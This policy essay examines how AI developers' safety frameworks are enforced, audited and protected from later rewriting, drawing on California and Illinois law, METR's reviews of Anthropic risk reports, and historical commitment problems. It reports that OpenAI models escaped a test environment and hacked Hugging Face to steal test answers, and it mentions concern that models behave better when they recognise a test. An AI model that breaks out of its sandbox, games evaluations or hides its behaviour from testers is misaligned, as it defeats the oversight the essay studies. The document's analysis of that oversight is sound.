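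Three months later, OpenAI made it harder to tell which of its promises the law enforces. On May 28, OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The *Frontier Governance Framework* overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, but the two may define catastrophic risk differently, and the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. If only the new document counts as the company's framework under SB 53, OpenAI could break a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework without violating its SB 53 duty to follow its framework. It could still be liable for misleading statements about that promise.

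### A model reaches the highest threshold

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Several experts told Nolan that the attack seemed to meet the definition of Critical in OpenAI's safety framework (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, 2026).

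If a model was Critical in cybersecurity, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A model qualified if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from only a general goal. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the Hugging Face attack, but accepted that the flaws might not have been severe enough for the first part of the definition. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. It later described GPT-5.6 Sol as High, not Critical.

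The attack also weakened OpenAI's position in the February dispute, at least for newer models. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI could hardly argue that they lacked long-range autonomy. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

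On August 7, OpenAI concluded that another upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 18, describes the company's response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Some training and testing of Astra continued under new security rules. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra with software, which it estimated added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

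OpenAI also announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it announced the update 11 days after concluding that Astra might already have reached that level. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical, and it still measured Astra against the Preparedness Framework.

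Whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt is hard to judge. It slowed down, at considerable cost, and its new security rules were stricter than the old ones. But it kept working on Astra, and the framework did not define the Critical standard that would allow work to resume, so OpenAI could end the halt by writing that standard itself. An outside reviewer could check whether OpenAI had written a standard, but would have no agreed way to judge whether it was good enough.

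Astra is a better example than GPT-5.3-Codex of a developer changing its rules after an awkward result, though the changes so far have mostly added safeguards. OpenAI tightened its practice before it changed the text of its framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes safeguards from research through release, including isolated test environments and close monitoring of models inside the company.

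### California sues under older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and announced a wider inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. The central allegation is that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

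According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit relies mainly on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, rather than on the breach of a safety framework. California is seeking court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. The $2,500 penalty is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but SB 53's main remedy is a fine, while under the older laws a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models.

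Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. OpenAI cannot rewrite the laws California is suing under, and revising its framework now would not change what it told the public earlier. If the court agrees with Bonta, a promise that OpenAI wrote for itself could still count against the company after being replaced. The state would have to prove that the promise was misleading, though, and a vague promise is hard to prove false.

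OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

In August, OpenAI proposed strengthening SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. If the legislature agreed, monitoring would become a legal requirement that OpenAI and its competitors could not drop by revising their frameworks.

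### Federal efforts to override the states

Congress could remove the state duties entirely, but it has not. It rejected an early proposal to ban state AI regulation. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, from the California Attorney General's Office, describes two further attempts: a proposed section of the annual defense bill, which 36 state attorneys general opposed, and a Federal Communications Commission inquiry into overriding state AI laws.

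In 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but it can direct federal agencies to challenge one in court. In the fall of 2026, Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord that promises "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The accord does not replace the state laws.

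Illinois has prepared for a federal law. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* explains that a developer will comply with SB 315 if it meets federal requirements that the state has designated as sufficient. A developer that fails to meet them also violates Illinois law, so the state's attorney general could enforce those requirements even if the federal government chose not to. Illinois would lose that power if Congress barred states from enforcing AI safety rules at all. Developers could then keep their frameworks, but California, New York and Illinois could no longer fine them for breaking them.

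## Outside evaluation and audit of AI developers' claims

An attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its safety framework only if someone discovers the breach. The Midas Project had to argue from OpenAI's published documents because it could not inspect GPT-5.3-Codex or the company's records. A reviewer with access to both could have settled part of that dispute, such as how widely OpenAI used the model internally. A reviewer's usefulness also depends on the question it has to answer.

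### Test results, compliance and adequacy

A reviewer may have to decide whether a reported test result is true, whether the developer followed its framework, or whether the framework is adequate. In the earlier example, the developer's framework required staff to monitor a model around the clock once it passed a hacking test. If the developer reports that a model failed, a reviewer can rerun the test, giving the model better tools or more time. If the model passed, a reviewer can check the monitoring logs against the framework. A reviewer can also ask whether constant monitoring is enough for a model that good at hacking.

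If the developer then changes the rule to one check a week, a reviewer of test results would report the same score as before. A reviewer of compliance would compare the logs with the new rule and find that the developer had obeyed it. Only a reviewer of adequacy could object that a weekly check is not enough.

Adequacy is also the hardest question, because the reviewer needs a standard from outside the framework, and experts often disagree on what it should be. The other two questions still matter, because a developer that misreports its test results can keep a very strict framework and never have to apply it.

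### Who reviews developers now

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, chooses its own tests but relies on developers to provide their models voluntarily. The EU's AI Office can demand access and judge adequacy under the AI Act. METR reviews developers' risk reports by agreement. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | Illinois audits |
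| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main question | What can the model do, and do its safeguards work? | Does the developer meet the AI Act? | Does the evidence support the developer's claim? | Did the developer follow the law and its own framework? |
| Who sets the criteria | The institute | EU law and the Commission | METR | Illinois law and the developer |
| Access | What the developer agrees to give | Can demand access to a model, including source code | What the developer agrees to give | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit |
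| Who pays | UK government | EU | Donors support METR | The developer |
| Publication | The institute publishes some results | The Commission must protect trade secrets | METR publishes, but Anthropic has had a veto | The developer must publish a redacted report |
| After a bad finding | The developer decides what to do | The Commission can require fixes, have a model withdrawn or impose a fine | The developer decides what to do | The attorney general can sue |

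The United States also has a voluntary federal review of new frontier models, set up by an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked in the Trump White House, argued that the review had become an approval process in practice, and that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get a model cleared. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* summarizes his argument. If Ball is right, outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply the government's criteria consistently, even though developers cannot weaken those criteria.

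### What an Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's rules on frameworks, and to explain any material deviation. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result of the audit. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can forbid note-taking or copying.

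None of this involves judging whether the safeguards are good enough, so the weekly checks would pass. The auditor's recommendations also concern improving compliance, and the law does not require the developer to adopt them.

A developer can also narrow the audit by choosing which document counts as its framework. OpenAI now has a separate framework for legal purposes. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi points out that Anthropic also wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic does the same in Illinois, an auditor might never have to check the better-known policy.

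The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The attorney general also gets a redacted copy, and can sue a developer that did not follow its framework. Under the bill's text, the audits and the duty to follow a framework both start on January 1, 2028, so the first auditors may have only a short record to examine.

Qualified auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires.

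### METR disputes a survey of 16 employees

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an outside reviewer can find. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Two more followed in 2026, both on Claude Opus 4.6.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It reasoned that the model could not replace even an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as biology. Most of Anthropic's tests of research ability had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

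METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* closely examines the survey of Anthropic employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was a chance of less than 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would therefore have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, although a 45% chance would hardly support a claim of very low risk.

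Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participating employees believed the model met the threshold. Five of them had first given a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them before reporting the result. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR said an accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after the follow-up, and one did not answer.

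METR also thought the follow-up could bias the results, because Anthropic had contacted only people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It was also concerned about the survey's wording, because one table included questions about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

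Even a perfect survey showing that a model cannot do the whole job would not have ruled out the danger. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction.

METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the claim that the risk was very low. It still agreed with the claim because its own tests supported it and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

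METR published two versions of the review. One covered the risk report as it stood on April 27, and the other took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. In the second version, METR dropped two objections, including the one about the missing answer, but kept the more serious ones about the 50% option and the danger of partial automation. The expected changes would therefore correct how Anthropic described its evidence without making the evidence much stronger. METR also recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer for chances below 1%.

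### METR's review of the sabotage report

The other 2026 review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, concerned the risk that Opus 4.6 would take harmful actions of its own accord, such as sabotaging safety research. Anthropic called the risk of a resulting catastrophe "very low but not negligible". It gave METR an unredacted text of the report and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR found the five redactions in the public version broadly reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them.

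METR had two major disagreements with the report. The first was about Anthropic's tests for harmful goals. Anthropic had not studied in depth whether the model behaved better when it recognized a test, and METR knew of some minor misbehavior that the tests had missed. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities, and again relied mainly on a small employee survey. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the tests.

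Anthropic privately told METR that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse on it than the company had publicly reported. This made METR less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected errors in the other experiments.

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but wrote that it was more confident because the model had already been public for weeks without a major incident. Using that evidence was sensible, but a reviewer deciding before release would not have it. METR's agreement is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's case would have passed a review before release.

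### The limits of voluntary review

METR's agreement with Anthropic for the research-automation review let the company veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and it allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it was never published. METR wants future agreements to allow the company only redactions.

METR got better terms for a wider study of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies decided which confidential evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the start that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions.

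Developers still decide what to submit. METR did not review the chemical and biological weapons sections of Anthropic's February report. At the time, Anthropic's protections against biological weapons had a serious gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside workers gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

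Anthropic itself disclosed the gap in a later risk report. METR might not have found it even with a wider assignment, since a review of a written argument can easily miss a safeguard that is switched off. An auditor who checked where the filters were running would have had a better chance. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so when Zvi wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*.

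### AVERI's levels and licensed verifiers

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, leads AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

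A published audit level would help readers tell a thorough audit from a quick look at documents that the company selected. But it would not show whether the auditor had checked the right things. If the auditor only had to check whether a developer had followed its framework, even a top-level audit could approve a developer whose framework was weak. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to compare developers' practices with outside standards, which would let auditors object to a weak framework.

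In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that governments could license independent companies to test AI systems. Hadfield calls this approach "regulatory markets". The companies would compete to develop better tests, and the government could withdraw the license of any company that was too lenient.

Ball also wants government-certified auditors, but would have them check each developer against its own published framework. Developers would then know what the auditors expected, which would resolve Ball's main complaint about the federal review. But they could change those expectations by rewriting the framework, so certifying the auditors would make them more trustworthy without making the rules stricter.

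### Amodei's outline for federal law

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a federal law that would go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the general pace of progress.

Under the outline, government agencies or licensed organizations would have to test frontier models for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret judgments.

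This would be an outside standard, because a developer could not make a risk acceptable by revising its framework. The power over internal use also matters, because one of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased and a power to block releases would not have covered it.

Amodei also wants evaluators to work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. They would judge whether its safety practices are adequate, and could come from the government or from licensed private organizations. Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* notes that Amodei suggests bank supervision as a model. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily admitted some evaluators, but Zvi reports that neither has given them full employee-like access, partly to protect its intellectual property.

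Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised AI legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto it.

### Objections to stronger review

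Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, told Business Standard that US developers are losing ground to cheaper Chinese models and want barriers they can define themselves. When Amodei made similar proposals in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) also predicted accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. The proposals would put costs and delays on Anthropic too, but this only partly answers the accusation because large companies can usually bear such costs more easily than new competitors. Applying the rules only to companies above a high revenue threshold, as Illinois does, would protect small companies better.

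The reviewers may also grow too close to the companies. An Illinois auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, but the developer chooses the auditor and can hire a different one next year. Experts also move between the two sides. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out California's law, lists one contributor who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser, Ball, who has joined OpenAI. A government could make auditors less dependent on developers by assigning them itself and paying them from a fee on developers. The movement of experts is a harder problem to solve while so few people understand frontier models.

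Opponents of prior approval also worry about cost and delay. At a webinar held by the Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group, Paul Steidler warned that a system like US drug approval would be slow and restrictive. The annual Illinois audits don't hold up releases, but Amodei's plan could, and METR's experience suggests that the delays might be long. METR took nine weeks to review and publish its findings on one section of one risk report, which did not cover Anthropic's more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Amodei himself calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race in which US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic chose to delay training its next model by at least that long, so a leading developer can evidently tolerate such a delay.

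Secrecy is a problem for government reviewers as well as for companies. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* argues that the US government's AI testing center should publish its methods so that outsiders can check its work, and points out that people trust federal encryption standards because the government developed them in the open. The comparison is useful but imperfect, since a developer could train a model on published test questions. A testing body could still publish how it chooses and scores questions while keeping the questions secret.

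The strongest objection to a blocking power is that nobody yet has good enough measures to decide when to use it. Desai, who notes that Amodei concedes this, argues that the government cannot enforce a capability threshold until those measures exist. Zvi supports testing and auditing but worries that they will be too weak, and that a company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without being candid. Ziosi and colleagues defend California's less demanding approach as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to detailed rules that may soon be outdated.

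That is a good reason not to write exact capability thresholds into a statute now, but a weaker reason to put off all judgments of adequacy. METR had no agreed threshold for automated research, but it could still show that a survey whose lowest answer was "less than 50%" did not establish a very low risk. A government reviewer could begin the same way, requiring the developer to prove its safety claim and refusing approval if the evidence is too weak. The reviewer would still have to decide how much evidence is enough, and the developer would need a way to appeal.

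## Which designs of review withstand a later change of rules

A reviewer with the power to refuse approval can lose that power in practice if the developer can rewrite the rules after a bad result. States have faced ten kinds of limits on rewriting their own rules, and most of these limits protected money already owed better than they protected the rule that created the debt.

### Ten features compared

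| Feature | Case that tested it | Did it hold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed reference date | Libyan oil concessions, Cerro Verde mine | Partly. Libya settled in oil but kept the fields, and the mine lost because the tribunal read its contract narrowly |
| Naming those affected | Byrd Amendment | Yes, but only because Congress had not named Canada |
| Notice and consultation | Byrd Amendment | No. The United States gave no notice and the law still took effect |
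| Review of the amendment itself | None | Unknown. No government appears to have used the NAFTA or USMCA procedure |
| Outside standard | Stran, Yukos | Yes against Greece, no against Russia |
| Automatic refund or payment | Lumber deposits, 1994 and 2006 | Partly. Most of the money came back through settlements |
| Enforcement by domestic courts | Byrd Amendment, Chinese tires | Yes, until Congress changed the law the courts applied |
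| Retaliation | Byrd Amendment | Partly. Congress repealed the law but let payments continue |
| Speed | Chinese tires | No. Congress needed only 12 weeks |
| Cost of leaving | Stran, Yukos | Greece paid to protect its standing, and Russia did not |

The naming and notice rules govern how a legislature makes a change but don't limit its content, so a determined legislature can satisfy both. The notice rule would have been stronger if it had barred amendments from taking effect until the notice period ended.

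A fixed date and an outside standard both limit the content of a change. A fixed date blocks good changes along with bad ones, which helps explain why arbitrators have read promises of a fixed date narrowly. An outside standard lets a reviewer accept a justified change, but the result of the review is harder to predict, as the judges' split in *Vegotex* showed.

Payment, court enforcement and speed depend on one another, because a state that holds the money during a long appeal has time to change the law. Delay would do less harm if the law in force when a case begins governed the whole case. Under that rule, the tire importers could have kept their victory however long the appeal took, unless Congress had overridden the rule too.

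### Why a ruler might want to be bound

Economists and political scientists study this as the problem of credible commitment. A promise is worth little if the party making it can later profit from breaking it. North and Weingast argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the same rule has very different effects depending on whether the ruler can easily revise it.

Their example is royal borrowing in England. The Stuart kings of the early 17th century forced their subjects to lend them money. In 1604–05 the Crown borrowed £111,891, supposedly for one year, and it still owed £20,363 in December 1609. A king who hopes to borrow again has some reason to repay, but that reason weakens during a war he may not survive, or when he finds another source of money. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late 13th century once Italian merchants were operating on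 a larger scale.

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements. Parliament represented wealthy people, who stood to lose if the king defaulted. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years, which North and Weingast take as evidence that lenders now trusted the government to repay.

On this account, the consent requirement worked because it gave a veto to people whom a broken promise would hurt. Canadian exporters have no such veto over US duty law, and an extra vote in Congress, which answers to US voters, may not protect them at all.

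Other scholars doubt that 1688 changed so much. Sussman and Yafeh (2002), in *Constitutions and commitment*, found that British interest rates stayed fairly high for much of the 18th century, rose and fell with political instability, and moved together with Dutch rates. Government debt also stayed low for nearly a century. Borrowing can rise tenfold from a small base and still be low, so the two accounts do not flatly contradict each other. But if lenders had quickly come to trust the new institutions, interest rates should have shown it more clearly.

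Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, offers a partial defense. Cox thinks the important change was that Parliament began to grant taxes for short periods instead of for the king's life. To measure the effect, Cox took the revenue that Parliament could let expire, discounted it by 10% for each year until the expiry date, and divided it by the Crown's total annual revenue. William and Mary had about £2.9 million a year, of which roughly £2.2 million could end within a year. After discounting, that was £2.0 million, or 69% of the total, compared with 7% for James II, the last king before the Revolution.

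Parliament also began to specify more often how the Crown should spend tax revenue, and to audit the accounts. Cox argues that both efforts would have been wasted without the power to cut off the money. An AI audit has the same weakness if a bad result has no consequences, or has consequences that the developer can cancel.

### How often states comply

In *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system*, Reich (2017) counted 141 WTO disputes from 1995 to 2015 that ended with a finding of at least one violation. In 27 of them, a winning country later asked for permission to retaliate. If such a request means that the loser had not complied, the compliance rate was about 80%. The measure is rough, since some losing countries comply after the request and some winners never make one.

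Cases also vary widely around the average. Of 75 complainants that won against the United States, 26 later requested retaliation, compared with one of 52 that won against developing countries. When the parties disagreed about whether a country had complied, WTO panels found full compliance in only 3 of 36 reports. That figure overstates noncompliance, because winners mostly ask for such a report when they already suspect a breach.

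Reich suggests that a country can benefit from delay, because it does not have to compensate anyone for past losses if it loses. Disputes that began in 1995–1999 took an average of 23 months from complaint to adoption of a ruling, and those that began in 2007–2011 took 28 months. A country could keep an illegal measure throughout that time. A refund with interest removes much of the advantage of delay, which is a good reason to prefer it to retaliation.

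Compliance also seems to depend on who has to act. Brewster and Chilton (2014), in *Supplying Compliance*, studied 37 WTO cases that the United States lost on the main issue. By early 2012 it had fully complied in 24 of them, or 65%. Non-compliance was 42 to 63 percentage points more likely, depending on the statistical model, if Congress had to pass a law than if the president or an agency could act alone. The complaining country's importance as a market for US exports, a measure of its power to retaliate, had no statistically significant effect. With only 37 cases, seven of which required Congress to act, the study is too small to rule out that retaliation helps.

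Peritz, in *Book and WTO Dispute Data*, reports that states comply less often with rulings of the WTO and the European Union's top court when domestic industries have the political power to obstruct compliance.

The difficulty of passing a law protects the winner when a ruling takes effect unless the legislature acts, as a refund order does, but it protects the loser when compliance requires a new law, as it did with the Byrd Amendment. A designer who expects the losing party to resist should therefore make the ruling take effect by default.

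In human rights cases, changing a rule is much harder than paying one person. The Strasbourg system classifies some judgments as "leading" cases, which the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly says usually reveal a wider problem affecting many people. European Implementation Network's *Justice Delayed and Justice Denied* counts 650 leading judgments that EU countries had not fully carried out by January 1, 2025. These included 45.7% of the leading judgments against EU countries from the previous ten years. For all Council of Europe member states, the network puts the share at 49.75%.

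Some cases in the backlog were recent, and some reforms were under way, so governments did not necessarily ignore half the judgments. The Council of Europe's *Widespread progress implementing European Court of Human Rights rulings, but challenges remain* also reports that member governments closed 194 leading cases in 2025, up from 161 in 2024. The two sets of figures do not show that states obey the WTO more than the human rights court, because Reich counts a case as non-compliance only if the winner asked to retaliate, while the human rights figures include every case that still needs work.

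### What a firm rule costs

Preventing a state from changing a rule also prevents it from correcting the rule's mistakes. If a treaty had frozen Commerce's pricing test in 2013, it would have protected exporters from the replacement test but also left them with the original's bad statistics. A state that cannot correct a rule that turns out badly also has less reason to accept review, and it may leave after losing a case.

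The WTO tried to leave its members some choice in how they respond to a ruling. The International Trade Administration's *WTO Statement of Administrative Action (Dispute Settlement Understanding)* explains that a panel cannot order a country to change its laws. The losing country can change the law, offer compensation such as lower tariffs, or do nothing and accept retaliation.

The United States still came to see the system as too intrusive. Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists five US complaints about the Appellate Body, including that it reviewed countries' domestic law and claimed its reports should serve as precedent. Precedent lets one exporter's victory protect the next, so it made WTO rulings more useful to exporters but less acceptable to the United States. Other complaints were about procedure, such as missed deadlines, so tightly binding rulings were probably not the only cause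 of US opposition.

The United States can avoid many WTO rulings without leaving the organization. On January 30, 2026, a panel ruled against US tax credits that favored domestic content. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no members, sending the case into what *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) calls "a legal void". On February 24, the United States blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal from 130 countries to start filling the vacancies, according to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026).

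A state can also benefit from threatening to leave without actually leaving. Legal 500 suggests that the United States could use the USMCA's new annual reviews to demand concessions. Canada depends more on the agreement, so the cost of leaving deters it more than it deters the United States.

Designers can reduce this conflict by letting a party change a rule if it pays compensation. Kuwait, for example, could take over Aminoil's concession but had to pay for it. Designers can also limit how long a rule stays fixed, as Peru's 15-year agreements did, or allow corrections while protecting results already reached. These compromises work best when money can repair the harm. They are less suitable for safety rules, because compensation does not undo a disaster.

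### A developer lowers its pass mark

Suppose an AI developer's framework requires its model to refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests, such as those for help making a weapon. The developer releases the model on June 1. On June 10 an auditor sends it 1,000 dangerous requests, and the model refuses 910, or 91%. On June 20 the developer lowers the pass mark to 90%. The auditor reports on July 1.

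| Rule in the audit contract or statute | June 1–19 | From June 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving reference to the framework on the day of the report | Pass | Pass |
| Moving reference to the framework on the day the model was in use | Fail | Pass |
| Fixed reference to the framework of June 1 | Fail | Fail until the model reaches 95% |
| 60-day waiting period with published reasons | Fail | Fail until August 19, then pass |
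| Review of the change before it takes effect | Fail | Fail unless the reviewer approves 90% |
| Minimum of 93% set by law | Fail | Fail until the model reaches 93% |

Applying the framework in force on the day of the report is the worst choice, because the developer can see the result and amend the framework to erase the failure before anyone publishes it. Applying the framework in force on each day at least preserves the finding for the first 19 days. Applying one fixed version throughout is the strictest choice, but it would also block a well-founded change.

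A waiting period prevents a developer from quickly changing the rule after a bad result, and the published reasons give critics something to examine. The waiting period does much less to constrain a developer that plans ahead. If the developer had expected to miss 95%, it could have announced the lower mark on April 2 and released the model on June 1 under the new rule.

A reviewer who examines the rule change itself can ask the developer the most useful question, which is what justifies the change. Lowering the required refusal rate from 95% to 90% doubles the number of dangerous requests the model may answer, from 50 to 100 in every 1,000. The developer might justify that by showing, for example, that it had added a separate filter that blocks the answers before users see them. The reviewer should reject the change if the developer's only reason is that the model scored 91%.

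A legal minimum works only if legislators set it close to the level that matters. A minimum of 80% would have made no difference here. Legislators would also have to decide what counts as a dangerous request, or a developer could raise its score by adding easy ones.

If the 1,000 requests are a random sample, chance could move the result by about 1.8 percentage points in either direction. The audit therefore shows fairly clearly that the model fell short of 95%, but not that it meets 90%. The auditor would need about 3,100 requests to reduce that margin to one point.

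### When the test is wrong

The developer may have a good objection to the result. Suppose the auditor checks all 1,000 requests and finds that 50 were harmless, such as questions about storing bleach safely. The model had correctly answered 45 of these and refused five. Excluding all 50, it refused 905 of 950 dangerous requests, or 95.3%, and passes under the original rule.

Correcting the test and lowering the pass mark both let the model pass, but only the correction still requires the next model to refuse 95% of dangerous requests. Under the lower mark, the next model may answer one in ten of them. An audit system should therefore make it easy to correct a faulty test and hard to lower the pass mark.

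The auditor also needs to check the requests the model refused, not only the 90 it answered. Otherwise the developer could look for mistakes only where they hurt its score. METR had a similar concern when Anthropic followed up only with employees whose survey answers implied more risk. Because 95.3% is so close to the pass mark, a new and larger test would be sensible before anyone relied on the result.

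### Clauses for a contract or statute

The following clauses combine the features that held up best. The numbers are examples.

1. The auditor judges each day's use of a model by the framework in force on that day. A later change does not alter the result for an earlier day.
2. The developer may strengthen a rule at any time. It must publish a weaker rule at least 60 days before that rule takes effect, with its reasons and any audit result that the change would reverse.
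3. If a change would turn a failed audit into a pass, the old rule stays in force until an independent reviewer approves the new one. The developer must prove that the change does not meaningfully increase the risk to the public. The reviewer must publish a decision within 60 days.
4. No framework may allow a model to refuse fewer than 93% of dangerous requests.
5. An auditor that finds a fault in a test may correct it at once. The auditor must check every question, keep the same pass mark, rescore every model that took the test, and publish the old and new results.
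6. Within seven days of a failed audit, the developer must restrict the model to users whom the regulator has approved. The restriction lasts until the model passes, even if the developer appeals.
7. The developer and the auditor may not change these clauses without the regulator's consent.

Unlike the USMCA's procedure for reviewing amendments, clause 3 makes overturning a result the trigger for review and keeps the old rule in place in the meantime. The developer bears the consequences if the reviewer is late, which is harsh, so a statute should also give the reviewer enough staff to meet the deadline.

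Clause 6 makes the consequence automatic, so the developer has to act to remove it. Clause 7 matters most in a private contract, because the developer pays the auditor and the two could otherwise agree to drop an inconvenient clause. The regulator represents people who would bear the risk, much as Parliament represented people who had money to lose.

The clauses could also make developers more cautious about what they promise. A company that cannot easily lower a 95% mark may choose 93% from the start, or replace the number with a vague commitment to "strong safeguards". Clause 4 limits this caution for one kind of test. For risks that nobody can yet measure well, a regulator may have to accept a weaker promise or judge the evidence case by case.

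Someone would also have to decide whether a change makes a rule weaker. A developer might raise the threshold for requests about biological weapons and lower it for requests about hacking. The safest approach would be to judge each threshold separately, so that raising one does not excuse lowering another.

### Where states and developers differ

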